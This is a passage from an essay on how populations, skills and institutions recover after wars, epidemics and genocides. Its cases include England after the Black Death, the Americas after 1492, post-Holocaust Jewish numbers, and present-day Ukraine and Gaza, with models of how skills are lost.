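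Most of these countries would probably have recovered without a baby boom. The economic study *Price of War* finds that wars between states killed an average of 3.5% of the pre-war population of the countries where the fighting took place, and other wars 0.74%. A country whose population grows 1% a year makes up a 3.5% loss in under four years and a 0.74% loss in about nine months. Many countries grew faster than that for much of the twentieth century. The finding that all belligerents recovered is therefore as much evidence of the century's growth rates as of how people respond to war. It also covers only whole countries, so it can't show what happened to a minority within one.

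Populations have recovered slowly, or not at all, where the deaths continued, where conquerors took the survivors' land and freedom, where descendants left the group, and where deaths already outnumbered births.

### England after the Black Death

England took almost three centuries to regain its population after the Black Death. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Stephen Broadberry and colleagues reconstructed the figures from manor records, tax returns and, for later years, parish registers.

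| Year | Population of England (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1348 | 4.8 |
| 1351 | 2.6 |
| 1377 | 2.5 |
| 1400 | 2.1 |
| 1450 | 1.9 |
| 1522 | 2.4 |
| 1541 | 2.8 |
| 1600 | 4.1 |
| 1650 | 5.3 |

The population fell by 46% in three years and then by another 27% over the next century. From 1541 to 1600 it grew by about 0.6% a year. If it had grown that fast from 1351, it would have been back to 4.8 million by about 1450. Instead, the population was at its lowest point around that time.

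The figures for medieval England are rough. The poll tax of 1377 is the nearest thing to a national count, and historians have to estimate and add the children it exempted and the adults who evaded it. Their estimates of the population before the plague range from about 4 million to over 6 million, but they all agree that the population stayed low for more than a century.

On Malthus's account, England's population should have grown quickly after the Black Death, since the survivors had more land each. Wages did rise, and by the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's pay bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. The most obvious reason the population didn't grow is that the plague came back. It struck much of the country in 1361–62, 1369, 1375 and 1390–91, and further epidemics followed in the fifteenth century. Chroniclers remembered the 1361 outbreak for killing children,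 who would have been the next generation's parents.

As a rough calculation, if the epidemic of 1361–62 killed 15% of the population and the next two killed 10% between them, the population must have grown by almost 0.9% a year the rest of the time to have fallen only from 2.6 to 2.5 million by 1377. The survivors may have been recovering about as fast as Malthus would have expected, but losing the gain in each new epidemic.

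Plague may not be the whole explanation. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue in *How the West "Invented" Fertility Restriction* (2013) that scarce labour after the plague raised wages and led landowners to switch from grain to livestock. In their account, this created work for young unmarried women, who then married later and had fewer children. But the historian John Hatcher found that death rates among the monks of Canterbury rose in the later fifteenth century, which suggests that disease was still holding the population down. Monks lived close together in a town, though, so they may have died younger than most people. Parish registers began only in 1538, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributed.

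Malthus's example of rapid recovery was the London plague of 1665, which may have left no trace after twenty years. But that was the last major plague epidemic in England, and London could draw on migrants from the rest of the country. England as a whole had no comparable source of migrants after 1348.

### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the Indigenous peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated in 1939 that they had numbered 8.4 million. In 1966, Henry Dobyns estimated 90 to 112 million by multiplying the low point of each population by 20 or 25, which assumes that 95 or 96% of the people had disappeared. A slightly different assumption would have changed his total by tens of millions. The geographer William Denevan's 1992 estimate of about 54 million is closer to what most researchers now accept. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019)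 combined regional estimates to reach about 60 million, and calculated that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600.

Denevan estimates that the Indigenous population of the Americas reached its low point around 1650, with between five and six million people left. But in the United States the low point came around 1900, when the census counted 237,000 American Indians.

Smallpox, measles and other diseases new to the Americas caused most of the deaths, and they returned repeatedly, as plague did in England. But the conquest also made it harder for survivors to recover between epidemics. Livi-Bacci's work on Hispaniola, the first island the Spanish settled, shows this best. He estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 people lived there in 1492. A Spanish count in 1514, four years before smallpox is known to have arrived, listed only about 26,000. The Spanish had forced people to mine gold,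 moved them away from their crops and split up families, so deaths rose and births fell.

The same diseases repeatedly struck the Guaraní in the Jesuit missions around Paraguay, but the missions gave them some protection from slave raids and forced labour, and the priests encouraged early marriage. The mission population grew to over 140,000 by 1732, partly because new converts moved in. Epidemics and famine then cut it by about half in the 1730s. Even so, the missions suggest that a people exposed to these diseases could recover between outbreaks if its food supply and families remained intact.

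After a 90% loss, recovery would have taken centuries in any case. If the Indigenous population had grown by 1% a year from 1650, it would have returned to its earlier size around 1880.

Whether the Indigenous population of the Americas has returned to its 1492 size depends on which estimate for that year is right. The World Bank counted about 42 million Indigenous people in Latin America around 2010, and the United States and Canada had between six and seven million more. The combined total is almost six times Kroeber's estimate for 1492, a little under Denevan's and about half of Dobyns's.

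Whether the Indigenous population of the Americas has recovered also depends on who counts as Indigenous. The number of people who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native in the US census, alone or with another race, rose from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. This 86% increase was too fast for births to explain, and most of it came from changes in how the Census Bureau asked about race and coded the answers, and in how people described themselves. In Latin America, by contrast, tens of millions of people have Indigenous ancestors but don't call themselves Indigenous. The total for the two continents can also rise even though many Indigenous peoples no longer exist.

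### The world Jewish population since 1939

There were about 16.6 million Jews in the world in 1939 and about 11 million in 1945. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola estimates that there were about 15.8 million in 2025. Eighty years after the Holocaust, the Jewish population was still below its 1939 level, while the world's population had more than tripled.

The Jewish population has grown by an average of about 0.45% a year since 1945. If that rate continues, it will return to its prewar size in the mid-2030s, some ninety years after the war. If it had grown as fast as the world's population, about 1.6% a year, it would have recovered by the early 1970s.

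The Jewish population has been slow to recover partly because the Nazis killed most of the Jews of Eastern Europe, who were younger and had larger families than Jews in Western Europe and America. They also killed more than a million children. DellaPergola has calculated that without the Holocaust there might be as many as 32 million Jews today, twice the actual number. This estimate is much less certain than the other figures, because it depends on assumed birth and assimilation rates for communities that no longer exist.

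Jewish population growth has also been very uneven. Palestine had around half a million Jews in 1945, and Israel now has over seven million, because of immigration and a fertility rate of about three children per woman. Outside Israel, the number has fallen from over ten million to under nine million, because many Jews moved to Israel and most of the communities they left had low fertility.

Others left the group without moving anywhere. DellaPergola's figure of 15.8 million covers what he calls the core Jewish population, meaning people who identify as Jewish, or who have Jewish parents and no other religion. Including everyone with at least one Jewish parent would bring the total to about 20 million. About 25 million people qualify to move to Israel under its Law of Return, which covers the grandchildren of Jews and the spouses of those eligible. A fair comparison with 1939 would use the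 same definition for both years. If only the present total uses a wider definition, the population may seem to have recovered long ago. The wider definitions would probably add less to the 1939 figure, because marriages between Jews and non-Jews were rarer then.

Every child born to a country's residents adds to its population, but a religious or ethnic group gains only the children who are raised in it or join it later. The group can therefore shrink even when its members have many descendants.

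### Ukraine

Ukraine has recovered from a far deadlier war than the present one. On official figures, the territory had 40.6 million people in 1940, about 34 million in 1945 and 40.8 million in 1957, twelve years after the Second World War ended. The total fertility rate was not especially high, at 2.8 in 1950 and 2.3 by the end of the decade, but the population was young, and there were 22.9 births and only 8.5 deaths per thousand people in 1950. In 2023, there were 5.4 births and 15.2 deaths per thousand.

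The Institute of Demography in Kyiv estimates that 28.5 million people lived in government-controlled Ukraine in mid-2026, according to h.ua's *Населення підконтрольної України скоротилося до 28,5 млн осіб* (2026). That is half a million fewer than an estimate for July 2026, which used data from mobile phone operators and state registers and had a margin of error of about 300,000. The two figures are for nearly the same date, so the difference may be largely a correction. The new figure is also not directly comparable with the official total of 41.1 million in early 2022, which included areas that Russia has since occupied.

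The institute attributes the decline mainly to migration rather than deaths. In August 2026, 4.43 million Ukrainians had temporary protection in the European Union. Even if all of them returned to government-controlled areas, the population there would be only about 33 million. It would then fall again, because deaths outnumber births by about 3.5 to one. The end of the war could also set off more emigration, since martial law has stopped most men of fighting age from leaving and some may want to join families abroad.

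*The Demographic Challenges to Ukraine's Economic Reconstruction* (Tverdostup, 2023) projects Ukraine's population to 2040 under six scenarios. In all of them it ends up between 34.6 and 35 million, around 20% below its 2021 level. More than a fifth of refugees stay abroad, many of them women of working age and their children. In one scenario, described in Emerging Europe's *Poland, Ukraine grapple with similar but subtly different demographic troubles*, returning refugees lift the population to a post-war peak of 35.2 million in 2035, after which it declines again. The working-age population falls by 25%.

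Tverdostup projects that Ukraine's population will be about 20% below its 2021 level by 2040, but the war accounts for only part of that decline. She notes that the population had already fallen by almost 20% between 1990 and 2021, or about 0.7% a year. At that rate, it would have been some 13% below its 2021 level by 2040 without an invasion, so her projection is about 8% below the earlier trend. Trend recovery is the easier standard for a shrinking country to meet, because the country could return to its trend without regaining its former population.

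Tverdostup's figures now look optimistic. Her longest war scenario had the fighting end in 2025, but Ukraine was still at war in October 2026. Герцен (2026) reports in a Russian magazine article, *Институт демографии Украины спрогнозировал сокращение населения страны до 25,5–26,8 млн*, that the Kyiv institute expects a population of 25.5 to 26.8 million by 2030. A figure for government-controlled territory alone would be expected to be lower, but the institute's forecast would still mean a further fall of at least 1.7 million in under four years.

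A baby boom would probably make little difference. Ukraine's total fertility rate had dropped to about one child per woman by 2024. At that rate, each generation will be about half the size of the last. The tsunami deaths in Aceh raised fertility by an estimated 0.7 children per woman, one of the largest effects researchers have measured. The same rise in Ukraine would bring the rate to about 1.7, still well below replacement level.

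*Population Reproduction After Intense Military Conflicts* (Gladun, Puhachova and colleagues, 2025), a study by demographers at the Kyiv institute, compares Ukraine with six countries that fought earlier wars: Iraq, Iran, Syria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Vietnam and Rwanda. Iraq, Iran, Vietnam and Rwanda grew despite their losses, and Syria recovered quickly despite huge emigration, because all five went to war with high fertility and young populations. Vietnam's population rose by more than 40% between 1960 and 1975, during one of the century's deadliest wars. Rwanda counted 7.2 million people in 1991, before the genocide, and 8.1 million in 2002.

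Bosnia's population had not recovered by 2013, when the census counted 3.5 million people, down from 4.4 million in 1991. The war of 1992–95 killed about 100,000 people, and most of the decline came from emigration. Births still exceeded deaths for some years after the war, which partly offset the loss. In Ukraine, deaths exceed births, and Gladun and colleagues think a full recovery is unlikely.

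Six countries are too few to separate the effect of fertility from that of emigration, and Bosnia had both low fertility and high emigration. Low fertility before a war doesn't always last. In France, deaths exceeded births in the late 1930s, yet fertility rose to about three children per woman just after the Second World War and stayed high for two decades, which demographers had not predicted. But French fertility before the war was around two children per woman, about twice Ukraine's present level.

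### Gaza

Gaza had one of the highest fertility rates in the region before the war that began in October 2023. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics put the total fertility rate at 3.9 children per woman for 2017 to 2019. The bureau estimated Gaza's population at 2.23 million in mid-2023 and 2.13 million at the end of 2025, a fall of about 4%. If the population had grown as the bureau expected before the war, it would have reached almost 2.4 million by then, so the shortfall from expected growth was already more than twice the fall in population.

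By late 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted over 70,000 deaths, or about 3% of the pre-war population. The true number is probably higher. A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat estimated that violence had killed about 75,000 people by early January 2025, when the ministry's count was around 46,000. About 100,000 people had also left Gaza.

If Gaza's population went back to growing by 2.5% a year, roughly its pre-war rate, it would regain its 2023 size in about two years. The war has killed about as large a share of people as the average interstate war, and the recovery calculation is similar to that for other fast-growing populations.

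Gaza's earlier population growth may not return soon. Births in the first half of 2025 were about 40% lower than in the first half of 2022. Some of these births may only be postponed, but hunger, the destruction of hospitals and the deaths of young adults could keep the number down for longer. Most of Gaza's homes are damaged or destroyed, and many more people might leave if they could. Ireland also had many more births than deaths after its famine, but emigration offset the surplus. Gaza's high fertility makes a quick recovery in numbers possible, unlike in Ukraine, but only if people can live there.

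### Past recovery times and falling fertility

More and more countries now have low fertility, like Ukraine, rather than high fertility, like Gaza. According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), fertility is below 2.1 births per woman in more than half of all countries, and the population has already peaked in 63 countries, which have 28% of the world's people. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024) reports that nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have fewer than 1.4 births per woman. If a war or epidemic killed 3% of the people in one of these countries, births at present rates could not make up the loss.

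Today's young age structure, rather than large families, accounts for 79% of the world population growth that the UN projects up to 2054. This growth is more vulnerable to disaster than growth from high fertility, because the deaths of many children and young adults would remove the future parents it depends on.

Growth may also end well before the 2080s, when the UN expects it to. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026, which they say has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reprints their summary. They fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that the country-specific trend was falling in 219 and levelling off in none. The model projects that world population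 will peak at about 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate world fertility at about 2.2 children per woman, which is above the replacement level for rich countries but may be below the level for the world as a whole.

Long extrapolations of falling fertility deserve less trust. *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) projects that humanity will die out by 2394. It assumes that the number of young children per adult will fall by 7.5% every five years for almost four centuries, as it did between 2019 and 2024. Those five years included a pandemic, so they are a poor basis for such a long projection, and people might well start having more children long before 2394.

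Swanson and Tayman also report that the UN's main projection assumes a total fertility rate of 1.84 in 2100. If fertility stayed there, each generation would be about 12% smaller than the last, and the population would eventually shrink by roughly 0.4% a year. A disaster that killed 10% of people would then reduce the population to a size it would otherwise have reached about 24 years later. At the 1% growth of the 1930s, the world would have recovered from the same loss in 11 years.

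Past recovery times are still a fair guide for countries with high fertility, including most of sub-Saharan Africa. The UN expects the populations of 126 countries and areas to keep growing until at least 2054. It also expects immigration to slow population decline in 50 others. Migration could help those countries repopulate after a disaster, as it helped Tokyo, but only if other places still had enough people for some to leave.

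## The loss of skills and knowledge

A population can regain its size through births decades before it recovers the skills its adults had. Mill thought a ravaged country could rebuild within a few years if its people kept their skill and knowledge. But when a disaster kills many adults, some of that knowledge is lost, and the children born afterward start without it.

### Training and tacit knowledge

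A child born the year after a disaster will take about thirty years to become a surgeon. Students already in training qualify sooner, so the supply of new surgeons never stops entirely, but it is slow to replace those who died.

Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors who each work for 40 years, so that 25 retire and 25 qualify every year. A disaster kills half the doctors in every age group. About 12 of the survivors now retire each year. If the medical schools still train 25 new doctors a year, it takes 40 years to get back to 1,000. Recovering in ten years would require more than 60 new doctors a year. But doctors also teach medicine, and if losing half the teachers halves the number of new doctors, the country stays at 500.

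The effect of losing skilled workers depends on who else died. If a disaster kills half the population, including half the doctors, each remaining doctor has as many patients as before. A shortage comes from selective loss, when a larger share of doctors than of patients dies. It can also arise in work that doesn't shrink with the population. A dam, for example, needs about the same crew whether it supplies one million people or two.

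Teachers are hard to do without because much of what they pass on is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and example and never fully write down. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) illustrates this with two expeditions to King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near the island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, and the Netsilik taught him how to dress in animal skins, catch seals and drive a dog team. His expedition survived and became the first to sail the whole Northwest Passage.

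The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin, who had about 130 men to feed, while Amundsen had six. But Netsilik methods included many details that a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. Women sewed with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread, and used a double stitch to make boots waterproof. Hunters probed a seal's breathing hole with a curved piece of antler to plan the harpoon thrust, then waited beside it in the dark, sometimes for hours, for a bit of down to move, showing that a seal had come.

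### The redundancy calculation

A skill disappears from a population when the last person who has it dies. If a disaster kills a share m of the people at random, and k people have the skill, the chance that all k of them die is m^k. If half the population dies and three people have the skill, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

| Share killed | 3 holders | 10 holders | 20 holders | 100 holders | Holders needed to keep the risk below 1% |
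|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% | under 0.01% | 44 |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 459 |

On these figures, any skill that a few hundred people share would survive every recorded disaster, as long as the deaths were random. A country with 10,000 nurses could lose 90% of its people and still have about 1,000 nurses.

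Rare skills are less safe than the table suggests, because an economy relies on many of them. If an economy has 1,000 rare skills with seven holders each, and half the population dies, each skill has a less than 1% chance of being lost, but about eight of them will probably vanish. The economy would need 17 holders of each skill to have a 99% chance of keeping all 1,000.

Some work also requires several kinds of specialist at once. Suppose a factory needs five different kinds of expert and the country has three of each. If each expert has a 50% chance of dying, the chance that at least one of every kind survives is only 51%.

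The formula assumes that people die independently, but bombs, floods and epidemics often kill colleagues together. Suppose 20 people have a skill, and a disaster destroys some places completely and spares others, so that each person has a 50% chance of dying. If the 20 work in 20 different places, the chance of losing them all is about one in a million. If they work at four institutes, it is about 6%. If they all work at one, it is 50%, the same as if only one person had the skill.

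### Occupations in a nuclear attack

Engineers in the same industry tend to live and work near each other, often in places an enemy would want to bomb. Pendleton (1966), in *A study of the demography of nuclear war*, estimated for the US Office of Civil Defense how attacks would change the make-up of the population. According to the bookseller Ptak, who has owned a copy, one scenario has casualties of 46% and lists the occupations that would lose most:

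| Occupation | Share killed |
|---|---|
| Aeronautical engineers | 86% |
| Salaried managers in transport equipment | 79% |
| Social scientists | 78% |
| Authors | 76% |

By the redundancy formula, a skill with ten holders would have a 0.04% chance of vanishing if they died at the average rate of 46%. If they died at the aeronautical engineers' rate, the chance would be 22%, about 500 times as high.

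These are the worst-hit occupations, so they aren't typical. The occupational figures also cover 70 cities, which helps explain why authors are on the list and farmers aren't. The United States had tens of thousands of aeronautical engineers in the 1960s, so even if 86% had died, thousands would have survived, though perhaps nobody who knew a particular engine or alloy.

In a paper for the Office of Civil Defense's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1967), Pendleton showed how much a bomb's effects depend on where it falls. He sampled people from Detroit's city directory, placed them at their home addresses and simulated two attacks centred on different neighbourhoods.

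| Per 1,000 people in the sample | Before | After the first attack | After the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Engineers | 11.4 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| Teachers | 16.2 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| Nurses | 8.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Labourers | 26.1 | 29.1 | 17.9 |

The first attack left the survivors with about a fifth fewer physicians per head, while the second left them with about a third more, evidently because the first hit a better-off part of the city. Detroit would have had fewer physicians in total in both cases. An attack during working hours would usually change the survivors' mix of occupations more, because people in the same occupation are even more concentrated at work than at home, but Pendleton found that the difference was generally small.

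Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such changes mattered. David Heer found that little would change except family status, because many people would be orphaned or widowed. Robert Dentler and Phillips Cutright expected large changes in occupation, religion and politics after small attacks on cities. Pendleton thought both methods were too crude. Heer had assumed that survival would differ only between city centres and the rings around them, while Dentler and Cutright had considered only attacks on population centres, with everyone at home. Lowry concluded that only imbalances of age would matter, but had not studied occupations.

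Pendleton still judged that none of the changes he found was large enough to prevent economic recovery. People with similar skills could take over some of the work, and a city with too few doctors could get them from a city with too many. Both remedies require finding out quickly who has survived and moving people. He also raised the dilemma of "saving lives versus saving skills". Evacuating children and old people first would save many of them, but it would leave fewer workers to support each dependant.

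His conclusion is reasonable for attacks that leave most of the country's specialists alive somewhere, but he inferred it from the size of the changes and didn't model whether the survivors could run the factories. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a later review, found that years of research had identified no single factor that would rule out recovery, but no way to prove the country would recover.

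### Dismissed scientists and bombed universities

German and Austrian universities lost both people and buildings under the Nazis, which lets researchers compare the two kinds of loss. From 1933, the regime dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost a large part of their staff while others lost nobody, and bomb damage also varied widely between departments.

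*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these differences to estimate how each loss affected research in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. If departments' output followed a bell curve, that would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move it to about the 48th.

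The dismissals still had a visible effect in 1980, when the bombing no longer did. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract successful colleagues. A department could fill its empty posts and still not recover, because the people it would once have attracted went elsewhere.

Mill would have expected the buildings to recover sooner than the people. But the dismissals destroyed less knowledge than deaths would have. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and went on working and teaching in Britain and America, so the world kept much of the knowledge that their old departments lost. For those departments, death might have had a similar effect to dismissal, although an exile can answer letters, take on students from home or come back after the war.

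The results also concern high-level research, where one exceptional person can make a large difference, so they are a poor guide to how fast a country could replace its electricians. And West Germany became one of the richest countries in the world while its science departments were still weakened by the loss.

Ukraine is now losing both scientists and university buildings. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers early in the war, and that 22% of top universities suffered physical destruction. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Papers take a long time to write and publish, so the early figures probably understate the effect.

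### How the Polar Inuit lost and regained the kayak

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland are the best-documented case of a people losing important technology. When explorers wintered with them in the 1850s and 1860s, the Inughuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They couldn't hunt caribou and could catch seals for only part of the year, according to Boyd and colleagues. They remembered that such tools had existed but didn't know how to make them.

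Boyd and colleagues attribute the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make the tools. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so no old kayaks were left to copy. By the redundancy calculation, a group this small had a real chance of losing a skill this way. If five people, all of them old, could build a kayak and an epidemic killed 80% of the old, the chance of losing all five would be 33%.

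The date must be wrong, however. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow report in *Introducing the North Water* (2018) that the Inughuit already lacked kayaks, bows and leisters when Europeans first met them in the 1810s. An earlier epidemic could still have been responsible, but *Life around the North Water ecosystem* describes a slower process, in which the Inughuit became isolated, their numbers dwindled, and they stopped building kayaks and other things that needed wood well before the nineteenth century. The archaeological evidence is also unsettled. The date of a kayak found north of Inughuit territory, reported in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017), suggests that people in the region were still using kayaks later than researchers had thought.

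A shortage of wood might explain the missing kayaks and bows, but not the missing entrance tunnels, which are made of snow, so some knowledge had evidently been lost as well.

*Living in an oasis* recounts that Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools when they reached the Inughuit in the early 1860s. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had left partly to escape the consequences of two killings he had committed. About 16 migrants joined about 100 Inughuit, whose population had fallen from 140 in the 1850s, partly because of diseases that foreigners had brought. One of the migrants, still alive in 1903, told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks and tunnels, shoot with bows and spear salmon. The migrants in turn adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own.

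The Inughuit adopted the tools at once, and their population later grew. European ships had been bringing wood since 1818, which must have made kayaks easier to build, but the Inughuit went more than forty years after that without building any. Around 1900, their new kayaks still looked like the broad ones of Baffin Island. There would be no reason for that resemblance if a few Inughuit had worked out the design themselves or had only been waiting for timber.

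### Tasmania and the size of the population

A population that is too small can also lose skills gradually, without any disaster. Joseph Henrich proposed this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off about 10,000 years ago, and archaeologists had found that its people later stopped making bone tools.

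In Henrich's model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners happen to do better. The more learners there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them will. On average, skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how much a typical learner loses in copying, and β measures how much learners vary. Harder skills have a larger α.

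If β is 1 and α is 7, the skill holds steady in a group of about 600, improves in a group of 4,000 and declines in a group of 200. A harder skill, with an α of 9, would hold steady in a group of about 4,500. A population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania before colonisation, would then keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

Because the model uses the logarithm of N, halving the population lowers the result by only 0.69β, whether it falls from ten million to five million or from 1,000 to 500. One disaster would therefore turn progress into decline only for skills that were improving slowly. Isolation could do more harm, since a group that loses touch with its neighbours can no longer learn from their best practitioners.

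Researchers dispute both the model and the Tasmanian evidence. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review that found no overall decline in Tasmanian technology. The bone tools that disappeared were simple, and Tasmanians went on to make more complex things, including canoes, clothes and stone tools. If that is right, the model may have little to explain.

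*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) found that the model's results largely held up under different assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy. The results of a later version, which other researchers had used to explain the spread of advanced tools in the Stone Age, did not hold up. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) also found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity, taken from the economist Herbert Simon.

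There are also small groups with very complex technology, as the anthropologist Dwight Read has pointed out. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises his argument. Inuit kayaks and clothing are examples. Henrich could answer that most Inuit groups were in contact with others, and that the Inughuit lost their kayaks while they were isolated.

Statistical comparisons of real societies disagree about whether larger populations have more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Mark Collard and colleagues, compares 40 farming and herding groups and finds that the larger groups had more tools, and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population size does. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that Collard and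 colleagues later concluded that more than two-thirds of all tests had failed to support the population hypothesis. Even the positive result for farmers and herders is ambiguous, because better tools can feed more people.

The 2019 study also included an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's planes, perhaps because planes from several were too many to remember and compare. The result counts against the idea that more examples always help. But the experiment tested how many predecessors one learner can learn from, so it provides little evidence about whether a band of 100 people can keep a skill that a population of 4,000 could.

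It seems likely, then, that a very small and isolated group can lose valuable skills, as the Inughuit did. The evidence that technology generally rises and falls with population is much weaker. Contact between groups may matter as much as population size. In a model from *Greater than the sum of its parts*, people who migrate between groups that have developed separately can combine what each group knows into things neither had before.

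### How lost skills come back

Most losses of skill after wars and disasters have been partial, and a country can repair a partial loss much faster than the forty years in the example of the doctors. It can keep people working longer, bring back retired workers, shorten courses, hire from abroad, and give some of the work to people with less training. A nurse, for example, can learn to set bones or deliver babies without becoming a doctor.

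Cambodia did several of these things. By commonly quoted figures, it had nearly 500 doctors before the Khmer Rouge took power in 1975 and about 50 when the regime fell in 1979. The rest had died or fled. The redundancy calculation predicts that medicine would survive a loss of 90% among 500 people, and it did. The medical school reopened within about a year and ran shortened courses taught by surviving Cambodian doctors and Vietnamese instructors. Cambodia had far more doctors within a decade, but an experienced surgeon takes longer than that to train.

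Written records also shorten the time it takes to learn a missing skill, mostly for people who already have a similar one. A chemist can learn a new process from a manual because she already knows how to handle a reaction and what the manual leaves out. Franklin's officers had plenty of books, but nobody on board had ever lived by hunting seals.

Teachers from outside have made the largest difference. Amundsen learned to live and travel in the Arctic during two winters with the Netsilik, and a group of 16 migrants restored the kayak to a people who had lacked it for at least four decades. Without Vietnamese instructors, Cambodia would have had to divide its 50 doctors between treating several million patients and training successors. If its neighbours had lost nine-tenths of their doctors at the same time, they would have had few instructors to send.

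## The loss of institutions and communities

Cambodia's surviving doctors could train successors only once the country had a working medical school again. A school is an institution, which here means a set of rules, the organisations that apply them, and people's expectation that others will follow them. A weekly market, for example, has rules about weights and prices, officials who enforce them, and traders who come because they expect to find customers.

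An institution can fail even if most of the people who used it survive. Suppose a market has 100 traders, and the trip is worthwhile only if at least 60 come. If an epidemic kills 30, the other 70 could keep the market going. But if 15 of them stay home because they expect too few others to come, only 55 will come, and they will have less reason to return the next week.

An institution can also survive the collapse of the organisation that ran it if people expect each other to keep using it. Somalia's government and central bank collapsed in 1991, but Somalis used the old banknotes for years afterwards because shopkeepers still accepted them. Some institutions also survive enormous numbers of deaths. In many English villages, the manor court kept meeting through the Black Death, recording which tenants had died and passing their land to heirs.

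People who say that a disaster destroyed a society's institutions may mean that the old ones stopped working, that different ones replaced them, or that the new ones were worse. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, serfdom disappeared from England in the centuries after the Black Death, but few descendants of serfs would have wanted it restored.

### Russian towns after the Holocaust

In 1939, 67% of Jews in Russia had white-collar jobs, compared with 15% of other Russians. *Social Structure and Development* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson, 2011) examines whether places where the Nazis had murdered this part of the middle class were still different decades later. The data cover 278 cities, 76 of which Germany had occupied, and 48 oblasts (regions), 11 of which it had occupied.

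The three economists tested whether having had a large Jewish community held a city back more in occupied Russia than elsewhere. Simply comparing occupied and unoccupied cities would have mixed the effects of the Holocaust with the war's other effects, and comparing cities that had many Jews with cities that had few would have picked up differences from before the war.

They found that for each percentage point of its 1939 population that was Jewish, an occupied city was about 7.7% smaller in 1989 than it would otherwise have been. The average occupied city had been 2% Jewish, so it was about 15% smaller. After adjusting for geography and the wartime relocation of arms factories, they found that the gap grew from 3.8% per percentage point in 1959 to 6.8% in 1989.

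Votes and incomes differed too. Each additional percentage point was associated with an 11% larger communist vote in the 1999 parliamentary election, which would raise a typical share of 28% to about 31%. Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated how much the murder and flight of Jews had shrunk the middle class in each oblast. Where this loss was one standard deviation larger, wages in 2002 were 9% lower and output per person about 12% lower. City wages showed a similar pattern, but most of those estimates could be due to chance.

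The effect on city size is suspiciously large, since the murder of 2% of residents can't directly make a city 15% smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the loss changed how these cities developed afterward. Local officials came mostly from the middle class, and Soviet planners allocated resources according to what a place had already achieved. A town that had lost many of its clerks and teachers might therefore have kept receiving less. This is plausible, but the data don't show it happening, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that some other difference between the cities could explain the effect.

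Among occupied cities alone, the effect falls to 2.5% per percentage point, or about 5% for the average city. This comparison is probably fairer because all of these cities went through the invasion. Cities with more Jews had not grown noticeably more slowly between 1926 and 1939, but the figures for those years are too imprecise to rule out a slow relative decline that had already begun.

The pattern could also be a geographical accident. Neighbouring towns tend to be alike, so two unrelated characteristics can easily correlate by chance. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, checked 27 studies of history's long-run effects by replacing the historical variable with similarly clustered random patterns. Only about a quarter of the results held up well. The Holocaust study's result was one of them, because random patterns predicted city size better than the real data in only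 about 1% of trials.

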